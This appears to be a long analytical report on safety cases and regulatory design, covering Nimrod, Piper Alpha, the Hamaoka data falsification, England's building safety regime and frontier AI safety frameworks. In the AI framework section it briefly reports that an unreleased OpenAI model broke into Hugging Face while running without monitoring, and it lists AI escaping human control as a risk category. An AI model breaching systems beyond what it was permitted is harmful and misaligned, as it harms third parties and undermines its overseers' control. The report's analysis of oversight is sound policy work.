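- **The document-centric view.** The aim is to produce a document instead of a convincing argument. Kelly calls this "the biggest bear-trap".
- **The approximation to the truth.** The authors claim that all identified hazards have acceptable controls and refer readers to the hazard log, the running list of hazards, where the position is less tidy.
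- **The prescriptive safety case.** The work has become routine, and the authors supply a great deal of detail that doesn't add up to an argument.
- **Shelf-ware.** The document is so hard to find or read that everyone is happy never to open it again.
- **The imbalance of skills.** The organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody able to challenge it.
- **The illusion of pictures.** Complex, coloured diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident.

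The imbalance of skills may be the most important of these, since a capable challenger could find most of the others.

The last trap concerns Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a method Kelly helped develop for drawing a safety case as a diagram in which lines connect claims to sub-claims and evidence. It makes gaps easier to see in a small case, but Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". Some researchers would also put the argument into formal logic so that software can check it. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that this improves the argument enough to be worth doing, partly because fewer people could then read it. In the staircase example, the software might detect the missing claim about the alarm, but it wouldn't detect the boxes.

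Errors of reasoning also occur in finished safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of fallacies, which followed common themes. Recurring mistakes in safety arguments include leaving out key evidence and drawing conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The owner of the office building would make the second mistake by arguing that the stairs are safe because nobody has ever been hurt on them.

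Three cases are too few to show how common fallacies are. A fallacy also doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because people can give bad reasons for a true conclusion. But it means that the document supports its conclusion less than it appears to, and that whoever approved it either missed the error or accepted it.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he did not want to abolish them after the Nimrod accident. The Nimrod Review proposed replacing them with "risk cases", because the new name would remind people that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. John McDermid and Kelly similarly thought engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should point out where it still needs work.

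Haddon-Cave proposed changing more than the name. He wanted one concise risk case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by a single risk register. The regulator and the armed services would write it instead of outside companies, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft would have a major role. It was also supposed to be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

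*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper mainly about safety cases for AI, reports that the Ministry of Defence accepted the need for a new approach to safety cases but reviewed and rejected risk cases. The military regulator's manual still uses the term "safety case".

The rejection may not have mattered much. Haddon-Cave's proposed definition of a risk case was "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. Someone who sets out to supply confirmation again starts from the conclusion, and could support it with a list of procedures. A regulator that owned the risk case would also have been badly placed to challenge it, having helped to write it. The stronger part of the proposal was to involve crews and mechanics, who could have corrected the entry about the Nimrod's hot duct.

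In *NYTimes*, a message in the thread where Ladkin wrote, an engineer suggested the more radical change of writing the document as an argument that the system is unsafe. Authors who found no dangers would at least have looked for them. But authors who work for the manufacturer could easily do this half-heartedly, and the engineer also wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews".

### Writing down the objections

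A less drastic repair is to keep the claim that the system is safe but require authors to record reasons to doubt it, which engineers call "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a small fire last year that filled the stairs with smoke in four minutes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, if the smoke machine produces cold smoke, the stairs might still be safe, but the machine's tests may be a poor guide to how hot smoke would spread.

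Hawkins builds defeaters into each stage of writing. After adding a level of claims, the writers look for serious challenges to it and decide how to deal with them before continuing. The paper's example is an insulin infusion pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The writers then find five challenges.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about how engineers wrote and reviewed the document |
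| Users may modify the pump | Tests showing that it is tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | Training, with checks and audits once the pump is in use |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how engineers compiled it, and a system for users to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log doesn't mention | A new entry in the log and a new claim in the risk argument |

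The allergic reactions show the method at its best, because looking for objections revealed a hazard that the original argument had left out. The response to the fourth challenge is weaker. It is that the log is complete because qualified people followed a rigorous, clearly defined process and others reviewed the result. This comes close to saying that all hazards were managed under a procedure, and in the example that procedure had just missed one. The reporting system would provide better evidence, but only once patients are using the pump.

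Hawkins asks the people writing a safety case to look for reasons their own argument might be wrong, called defeaters, while they can still change the design. Writers who want the system to pass can list weak objections and answer them all, so Hawkins adds an independent review. Hawkins also recommends keeping a record of the answered objections so that a reviewer can judge whether the writers took the task seriously.

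In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also consider objections when they assess a case. They examine whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives counter-arguments, and which risks remain. The staircase case, for example, could have valid logic but still do badly against counter-arguments if nobody had asked about cold smoke.

### A reviewer who tries to break the case

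Rae suggested on the mailing list that engineers imagine the system lacks the properties it needs, then ask which tests would reveal this. In the decayed staircase case, engineers who asked this would rule out the inspection reports as evidence, because the reports were about equally likely whether or not the staircase was sound (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Bishop (2014), in *Safety Cases*, a reply to Rae, says that Britain's nuclear regulator already requires "independent confidence building measures", which are separate from the supplier's work and could in principle disprove the claim that the system is acceptable. If those carrying them out try hard to disprove the claim and fail, that is a much better reason for confidence than another favourable document.

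Offshore oil regulators in Britain and Australia also rely on challenging safety cases. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but argues that it is why these regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously questioning each case. Wilkinson says Leveson pays too little attention to this, and adds that such regulators have seemed to have better pay and status than their American counterparts. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore system and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so this is a well-informed insider's view.

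QinetiQ's sign-off of the Nimrod safety case showed that a reviewer's independence is not enough. A reviewer who is asked to approve a safety case can finish by approving it. If the task is instead to find flaws, the reviewer has to produce the attempts that failed. A customer could ask to see those attempts, which would be harder to fake than a signature.

### Keeping the case true

A good safety case can become false when the circumstances it describes change. If a new company moves into the fourth floor with twice as many staff, the old drills no longer show that everyone can leave in six minutes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many engineers struggle with such changes because they lack a systematic way to trace which parts of the argument a change affects. The growing size and complexity of safety cases make this harder.

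Hawkins connects claims in the risk argument to separate "operational arguments" about how people use and maintain the system. A calculated failure rate may depend on mechanics servicing a part at certain intervals. The engineers record that assumption when they write the case, and the operator later supplies the maintenance records. If the mechanics are late, everyone can see from the records which claim is in doubt.

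Writing down assumptions conflicts somewhat with Haddon-Cave's wish for short documents, because each one makes the safety case longer. The most useful assumptions to record are probably those that would change a decision if they turned out to be wrong.

### Safety cases compared with prescriptive certification

A safety case has to spell out its argument, but DO-178C, the current standard for airliner software, doesn't write out the argument behind its objectives. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reconstructs part of it. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby finds seven in the section on checking that the software's main requirements correctly represent what the aircraft system needs. Two of the seven directly support that claim by showing that the requirements leave nothing out and add nothing extraneous. Some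 of the other five, such as the objective that engineers must be able to verify each requirement, seem intended to increase confidence in the result.

A developer can comply with DO-178C without knowing the reasoning behind its methods. That reasoning matters when a developer wants to use a new method. The standard allows alternatives if developers explain how they meet its objectives, but this is hard to do without knowing why the standard uses its own methods.

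Prescription may still be the better choice where systems are very similar. Leveson compared safety cases with the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson replied that the Navy can prescribe measures because one organisation runs a few classes of similar submarines, whereas many companies run oil platforms and drilling rigs of very different designs. Wilkinson's point is consistent with Rushby's explanation of why standards have worked well for airliners.

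There is very little direct evidence about how safety cases affect accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support her. But those figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether accidents became more or less common at that point. The industry also changed in many other ways over the same years.

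In 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on Britain's safety case rules. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry believed than of how many accidents the rules prevented.

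Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They describe reports on successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes" and note that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. A safety case also takes money and effort from other safety work, so it could be useful and still be a worse choice than, say, more testing.

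They outline a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would measure engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument could plausibly make very little difference for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but reduce such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They doubt that industry would pay for the study.

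Hawkins, one of the study's proposers, later chose the insulin pump to illustrate the use of defeaters. By the paper's own standard, such an example can explain a method but can't show that it works in industry.

A smaller experiment could at least test the reviewers. Researchers could put the same known error, such as the false claim that a duct is hot only while the engines start, into a safety case and a compliance file, then give each document to a different group of experienced assessors. The share of assessors in each group who missed the error would show how easily an unsafe system could pass each kind of review.

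## Which regulatory designs keep attention on hazards?

Someone will read a safety case looking for flaws only if the law gives them the time, access and authority to do so. Legislators have tried several other arrangements. Each protects some of the five premises and relies on trust for the rest.

| Design | Premises it mainly protects | Main cost | How companies game it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
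| General duty to reduce risk | Coverage and adequacy | Regulators who can judge engineering arguments | Understating the probability of an accident |
| Compulsory planning | Coverage | Managers' and analysts' time | Buying or copying a plan |
| Periodic review and retrofitting | Currency | New equipment and long shutdowns | Choosing favourable data |
| Named accountable persons | Performance | Fees, delays and personal liability | Producing documents that protect the person named |
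| Surprise inspections, incident reports and whistleblowing | Performance and currency | Inspectors, and protection for people who speak up | Hiding problems and discouraging reports |
| Prescriptive rules | Performance, because checking is easy | Measures that some sites don't need | Meeting the wording only |

### A duty with no list attached

In 1972 a British committee chaired by Lord Robens reported that the country had too much safety law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations applied to workplaces, and the committee thought so much detail encouraged people to see safety as the government's business. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which followed the report, requires every employer to protect its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

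The courts had already explained that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 30 years:

10 deaths × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 30 years = 0.015 deaths prevented

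The British government values each death prevented at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit £30,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £100,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the employer has to buy the valve because it costs less than £300,000.

This duty covers more hazards than any list can. The owner of the office building could not excuse the cable hole above the ceiling by saying that no rule mentioned it. But the calculation depends on the employer's estimate of the probability. If an analyst writes 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to £300 and the employer no longer has to install the valve. The Nimrod team's use of the word "improbable" had the same effect.

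Someone outside the company therefore has to challenge the estimate, and should do so before an accident. Nobody did this effectively offshore until after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 men. The system of work permits had broken down, so when the crew started a pump that night, they did not know its safety valve was missing. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Lord Cullen's inquiry reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test how the platform was managed.

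Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case for its own installation, and that the Health and Safety Executive take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Operators now need the regulator to accept their safety case before they can run a platform. This makes the general duty much more expensive to enforce, but it lets an engineer outside the company dispute the operator's numbers before an accident.

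### Making companies plan

In 2003, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described when it makes sense to require planning instead of particular measures or results. If sites are much alike, the regulator can prescribe the measures. If results are easy to observe, it can set a target and check the results. Management-based regulation, their term for compulsory planning, is for cases where neither is true. Food factories are a good example, because harmful bacteria are hard to see in the finished product and a cheese plant needs different precautions from a slaughterhouse. The rules therefore require each factory to find the steps where contamination could happen, decide how to control them and keep records.

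Coglianese and Lazer did not think a planning requirement would work by itself. A company knows more than its regulator about its own process, but it may not want to act on what it finds, and the regulator has to be able to tell a serious plan from an empty one. The ready-made manuals on Norwegian cargo ships are an example of what happens when a regulator can't tell the difference.

The best evidence on whether planning changes anything comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, more than a dozen American states required factories to plan how they would use and release fewer toxic chemicals, though most of these states did not require factories to carry out the plans. The economist Lori Bennear compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere and found that the planning rules cut reported releases by roughly 30%, but that the effect lasted only about six years.

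The factories may have found the cheap improvements in their first plans and had few left to make. Or planning may have become a routine, with staff changing the date on last year's document. These explanations call for different responses, because only the second is a failure of the rule. The factories also reported their own releases. A daily leak is easier to notice than an explosion that has never happened, and stopping it saves more money, so the effect of a planning rule for rare disasters could well fade faster.

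### Duties to look again

Keeping safety assessments up to date requires a rule that makes people reopen questions they have already answered. In many countries, a nuclear operator must carry out a periodic safety review about every ten years, comparing the plant with current standards and knowledge. The scope of the review matters. Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 passed such a review a month before the tsunami, but that review concentrated on ageing equipment.

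Finding a gap is also useless unless someone has to close it. The American nuclear regulator can require improvements at existing plants, but to go beyond what it considers adequate protection, it must show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost. This protects operators from endless demands and puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas the British duty puts it on the employer.

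After Fukushima, the European Union reviewed its nuclear plants using "stress tests". Engineers assumed a flood worse than a plant's official worst case, instead of asking whether the plant could withstand that case. They looked for the "cliff edge", the point at which a little more water would disable everything at once. They did the same for earthquakes and for losing power or cooling, and teams from other countries reviewed the results. The European Commission found that nearly all the plants needed improvements and put the cost at €10–25 billion.

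A test like this could have identified the low-lying generators and batteries at Fukushima Daiichi as a weakness, regardless of what anyone believed about the Japan Trench. But the European tests were voluntary and happened only once.

Japan made its new duty permanent. Rules that came into force in July 2013 apply to existing reactors as well as new ones, and no reactor may restart until the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), created in 2012, has reviewed it against those rules. Operators have had to recalculate the worst earthquakes and tsunamis their plants could face and change the plants accordingly. The NRA's *FY 2021 Annual Report*, for instance, lists design changes at the Shimane plant.

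The NRA has enforced the rules even when this was costly. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner missed a deadline for building a backup control centre. In 2024 the NRA refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

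### How Hamaoka's engineers chose their earthquake

The Hamaoka plant, about 200 km west of Tokyo, stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. The applications required a design earthquake, which is the strongest shaking the reactors would have to withstand.

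Nobody knows exactly how a fault will break, so engineers simulate the shaking many times under different conditions. Chubu told the regulator that it had produced sets of 20 simulated waves and used the wave closest to each set's average as its "representative wave". According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), an outside committee of lawyers found that staff had instead picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average.

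A made-up example shows why this is hard to catch. Suppose honest simulations would average 100 units of shaking, and the engineers prefer a run that gave 80. If they have enough runs to choose from, they can fill the rest of the set of 20 with runs a little below and a little above 80. The preferred run is then closest to the set's average, as the method requires, and a reviewer who repeats the arithmetic will find no mistake. Honest and dishonest sets both pass this check, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The reviewer would have to see the runs the engineers left out to detect the trick.

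The committee examined 225 suspect assessments and confirmed misconduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because too little material survived, according to 张. The manipulation had begun by about 2012, before the new rules took effect. Yet Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026) reports that the regulator had broadly approved the plant's design earthquake in September 2023.

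A whistleblower exposed the manipulation. Employees had raised concerns inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them. In February 2025 the NRA received a report through a legal channel for whistleblowers, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). It began questioning Chubu that May. The manipulation continued, and an inspection later found that the company had overwritten data after the inquiry began. "We suspect there was a cover-up," the NRA's chairman said in Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

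The NRA halted its review and ordered a report from Chubu, with penalties for false statements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* says the authority cancelled the review, while The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026) says the authority only paused it. Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, which made the difference irrelevant, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. In November the company gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. It asked one retired president to return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December, Japanese media reported that NRA officials had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, with a penalty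 likely by the end of the year.

Japan's 2013 rules did well on currency, since they forced Chubu to reconsider the earthquake it had planned for. They failed on performance, and may have added to the temptation to falsify data. A higher earthquake estimate could have meant more strengthening work and a longer wait, and according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team whose review was dragging on. But because the rules required the review to be finished before the restart, the reactors never ran on the basis of the false figures.

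A similar case preceded Hamaoka. Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021) reports that the owner of Tsuruga 2 had altered geological records in a way that made the fault beneath the reactor look less active, and that the NRA stopped its review in 2021. After Hamaoka, the NRA planned to urge other utilities to prepare their documents properly. This is a weak remedy, because it asks the same companies for the same kind of document. The NRA could instead choose the simulation conditions itself, or rerun a random sample, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. In *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion for Hamaoka* (2026), CNIC also demands a review of past screening. CNIC opposes nuclear power, but its demand seems reasonable, since an insider's tip exposed Hamaoka and the lack of a tip elsewhere is weak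 evidence that other plants' data are sound.

### A named person for every tall building

On the Nimrod, three organisations each assumed that another had done the checking. The Building Safety Act 2022, Britain's main legal response to the Grenfell fire, is meant to prevent this in England by giving every occupied residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys a "principal accountable person". That person must register the building, assess the risks of fire and structural failure, and write a safety case report. They must also apply for a Building Assessment Certificate when the Building Safety Regulator tells them to. Building work has to pass separate checks called gateways, with gateway 2 before construction and gateway 3 before anyone moves in.

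Most of the early applicants for a certificate failed.

| Date | Approved | Refused | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 45 | 125 | 26% |
| 1 December 2025 | 166 | 448 | 27% |
| 19 May 2026 | 354 | 658 | 35% |

The July figures come from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*, and the December figures come from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2025). The May figures come from the regulator's reply to an information request, which Brocade, a building-safety vendor, reproduced.

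Some of the refusals reflect gaps that a safety case should expose. A few reports did not mention structural failure at all, and some owners assumed that their existing fire risk assessment was all they needed. A regulator who only checked that assessment against the fire rules would have passed them. The regulator caught these omissions because owners had to present an argument about the whole building, and the person reading it knew what was missing.

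Nobody can say how many refusals were of this kind, because the regulator doesn't record its reasons as data. Inside Housing's *What is going on with Building Assessment Certificates?* warns that some owners had failed to follow the process although their buildings might be safe. A refusal for a missing plan to consult residents counts the same in the table as a refusal for walls that let fire through. It is strange that a regime meant to keep attention on hazards doesn't record this difference, and it would be fairly easy to start.

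The "person" is also usually an organisation. Among decided cases in May 2026, registered social landlords won approval about half the time, local authorities 20% of the time, and companies through which residents manage their own block 16–19%. Some groups are small, and the regulator did not call buildings in at random, so the gaps may partly reflect the age and type of building. But residents who run their block in their spare time are unlikely to have a structural engineer among them, so they may not be able to find the hazards they are responsible for.

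It may also encourage them to write too much. The safety cases ran from two and a half pages to 732, and the regulator's adviser thought 30 to 40 pages was best.

The regulator also has a backlog. By May 2026 it had made decisions on 1,012 of the 13,699 registered buildings. It had made 398 of those decisions since the start of December, or about 70 a month, and at that pace the rest would take nearly fifteen years. An average decision cost £23,084 in late 2025, so the remaining 12,687 would cost about £290 million, excluding repairs.

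Gateway 2 had similar trouble, but its approval rate then rose quickly. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* shows that about 70% of applications failed or were withdrawn in the first 18 months, and 40% of those failed the initial check for completeness. A House of Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable", according to the Fire Protection Association's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*. The regulator's later *Building control approval application data* shows that it approved 370 of 403 applications, or 92%, in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Applications for new buildings still took a median of 20 weeks, against a target of 12.

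The regulator presents the 92% as progress, and it may be. Builders have had three years to learn what it requires, and it has more specialists. But a regulator under pressure to approve homes could reach the same figure by passing more bad designs, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Comparing finished buildings with their approved designs would give better evidence, but no new building that passed gateway 2 had yet reached its final assessment at gateway 3. The Act does at least require an independent review of itself, which Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026) reports the government launched in December 2026.

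### Checks that don't start with the file

One worker at the Karachi garment factory said the fire extinguishers came out only on audit days. Surprise visits protect performance better than any document because they let inspectors see an ordinary day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power site. But even inspectors on site can miss hazards if they look at the wrong things. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid while inspectors worked on site. Workers found the hole during repairs in 2002.

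Incident reports can show that the rules themselves are wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The United States then set up a national scheme for pilots to report errors confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

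A regulator that grants this immunity gives up some punishments in order to learn about near misses it would otherwise never hear of. But turning the number of reports into a target would discourage people from reporting, as with injury records.

Whistleblowers matter most when an operator has falsified its safety records, as at Hamaoka, and they need protection from their employers. In 2000 an inspector told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials gave TEPCO the inspector's name, and the public learned of the concealment only two years later. A whistleblower's 2025 report about Hamaoka led to an inquiry within three months, but the manipulation had gone on for at least twelve years by then, so regulators should not rely on a tip arriving in time.

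### The case for telling people exactly what to do

All of these designs need people who can judge what they find, and such people are scarce. England's building regulator draws on 176 staff and 506 outside specialists, including 135 structural engineers and 111 fire service professionals, for its building control work, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals*. The scarcity of experts is the main objection to open-ended duties. A regulator without them can't tell whether a long argument is a good one, which encourages companies to write more.

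Grenfell is evidence for this objection. The British rule on cladding already set a goal, which was that a tall building's outer walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". Few people in the industry or in building control could judge whether a wall met that goal, so they relied on guidance and on labels such as Class 0. In effect they turned the goal back into a checklist, but nobody had designed that checklist as a complete set of rules. In December 2018 the government banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. The ban rules out some timber walls that might have been safe, but a site manager can check a delivery of panels against it in minutes.

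Prescriptive rules work best when engineers understand the hazard, one remedy suits nearly every site, and an inspector can see whether it is in place. Tractor rollovers, which can crush the driver, meet all three conditions. Sweden required protective frames on new tractors from 1959 and later on old ones, and rollover deaths fell from more than ten a year per 100,000 tractors to less than one. Requiring each farmer to write a rollover safety case would have cost far more and probably saved fewer people.

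Oil platforms and nuclear plants are few, large and different from one another, so a separate safety argument for each is worth the cost. The choice is less clear for tall blocks of flats. Many of the 13,699 have unusual alterations that only somebody studying that building would find, but tall blocks also share hazards that engineers have known about for decades. In 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a London tower assembled from large concrete panels, and killed four people. Nearly sixty years later, the building regulator's first batch of cases includes panel towers that still have a gas supply and no record of safety work. The government could simply order the owners of these towers to strengthen them or remove the gas supply.

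## What do AI safety frameworks and codes require of developers?

The conditions that make a prescriptive rule work for tractor rollovers don't hold for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even the developers are still finding out what each new model can do, and nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it could help someone build a weapon. Governments have mostly chosen the planning approach that Coglianese and Lazer described, in which each developer writes its own safety plan and must by law follow it.

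Companies began publishing safety frameworks before AI safety laws were passed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

AI safety frameworks and codes can require a developer to produce a document, carry out an activity or achieve a result. In an office building, for example, a signed fire door policy is a document, a yearly inspection is an activity, and stairs free of smoke are a result. The AI frameworks and codes contain many duties of the first two kinds but few of the third, and they usually let the developer judge whether it has achieved the result.

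### From threshold to release at Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out what happens before the public can use a Google model that may be very good at breaking into computer systems.

The company has already identified the risks it considers most serious: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. For each, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level", the minimum a model must be able to do to lead to that harm. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

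Evaluators then test a new model before its first public release on the attack scenarios the company has worked out, giving it the kinds of tools users would probably add. They also set an alert threshold that the model should cross before it reaches the critical level. Crossing it usually leads to new safeguards, but if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, though a team under pressure to release the model would also want to reach that conclusion.

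Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who stole them could remove the model's other protections. Others limit what users can do, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or checking who its users are. The company then assesses the remaining risk and, for a model at a critical level, adds a safety case. An internal body decides whether the risk is acceptable.

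Of Google's requirements, the tests and safeguards are activities, and the safety case is a document. The only required result is an acceptable level of remaining risk, for which Google sets no number. Its assessors may consider whether rival models have the same capability and weaker safeguards, since another model with that capability would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the total risk can keep rising even though none of them finds its own share unacceptable.

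If a model tests below all the thresholds, the framework treats its risk as acceptable without any of the later steps, so it relies heavily on the tests not underestimating the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

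### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

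Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon make a strong argument that the model won't make such an attack significantly more likely. This recommendation comes close to specifying a result, but Anthropic's own plan for these models consists of activities, such as extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and advising policymakers on how to detect the threat early. For models that could help with less advanced weapons, the company expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee it.

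Anthropic still promises to delay a model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of those competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' dangers, its safeguards, and whether the models' benefits justify the remaining risk. If a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, so it can comply by documenting a change instead of maintaining the safeguard. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. The board and an oversight trust must also approve it if its argument depends heavily on the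 risks that other companies' models already pose. A yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The policy also shows how hard it can be to define a threshold. One sign that AI has begun to automate AI research would be a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient with it, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one:

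9 × 9 = an 81-fold gain in one year

Even that definition didn't make clear whether to count a year in which progress stayed level but would have slowed without AI's help. In the July version, Anthropic excludes such years and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has also stopped listing specific controls for future models, because it found the lists too rigid, and now sets out what a good argument for safety would have to show. This is a move from prescriptive rules towards goal-setting ones, and Anthropic is both the operator and, for the most part, the regulator.

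### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI keeps its own safety policy separate from the document it wrote for regulators. The policy, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas in which a model's abilities could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.

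In September 2026 this process produced its first "Critical" rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating obliged the company to add stronger safeguards, which is how the threshold is meant to work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is written for regulators and covers both California's law and the EU code. It sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, although most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. It sensibly treats the results of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

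Both OpenAI documents may soon be out of date. The company announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be in place before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration. The timing matters because a model can do harm before the company decides whether to release it, as the one that broke into Hugging Face did.

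Across the wider industry, safety policies cover administration more consistently than when to stop development. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 describe who is accountable and how the company will update the policy. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven cover how testers should draw out a model's full abilities.

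### The EU code, step by step

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to meet these duties, so independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers them.

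| Step | What the developer has to do | What the duty asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date | Document and activity |
| Identification | Look for systemic risks and describe how each could cause harm | Activity |
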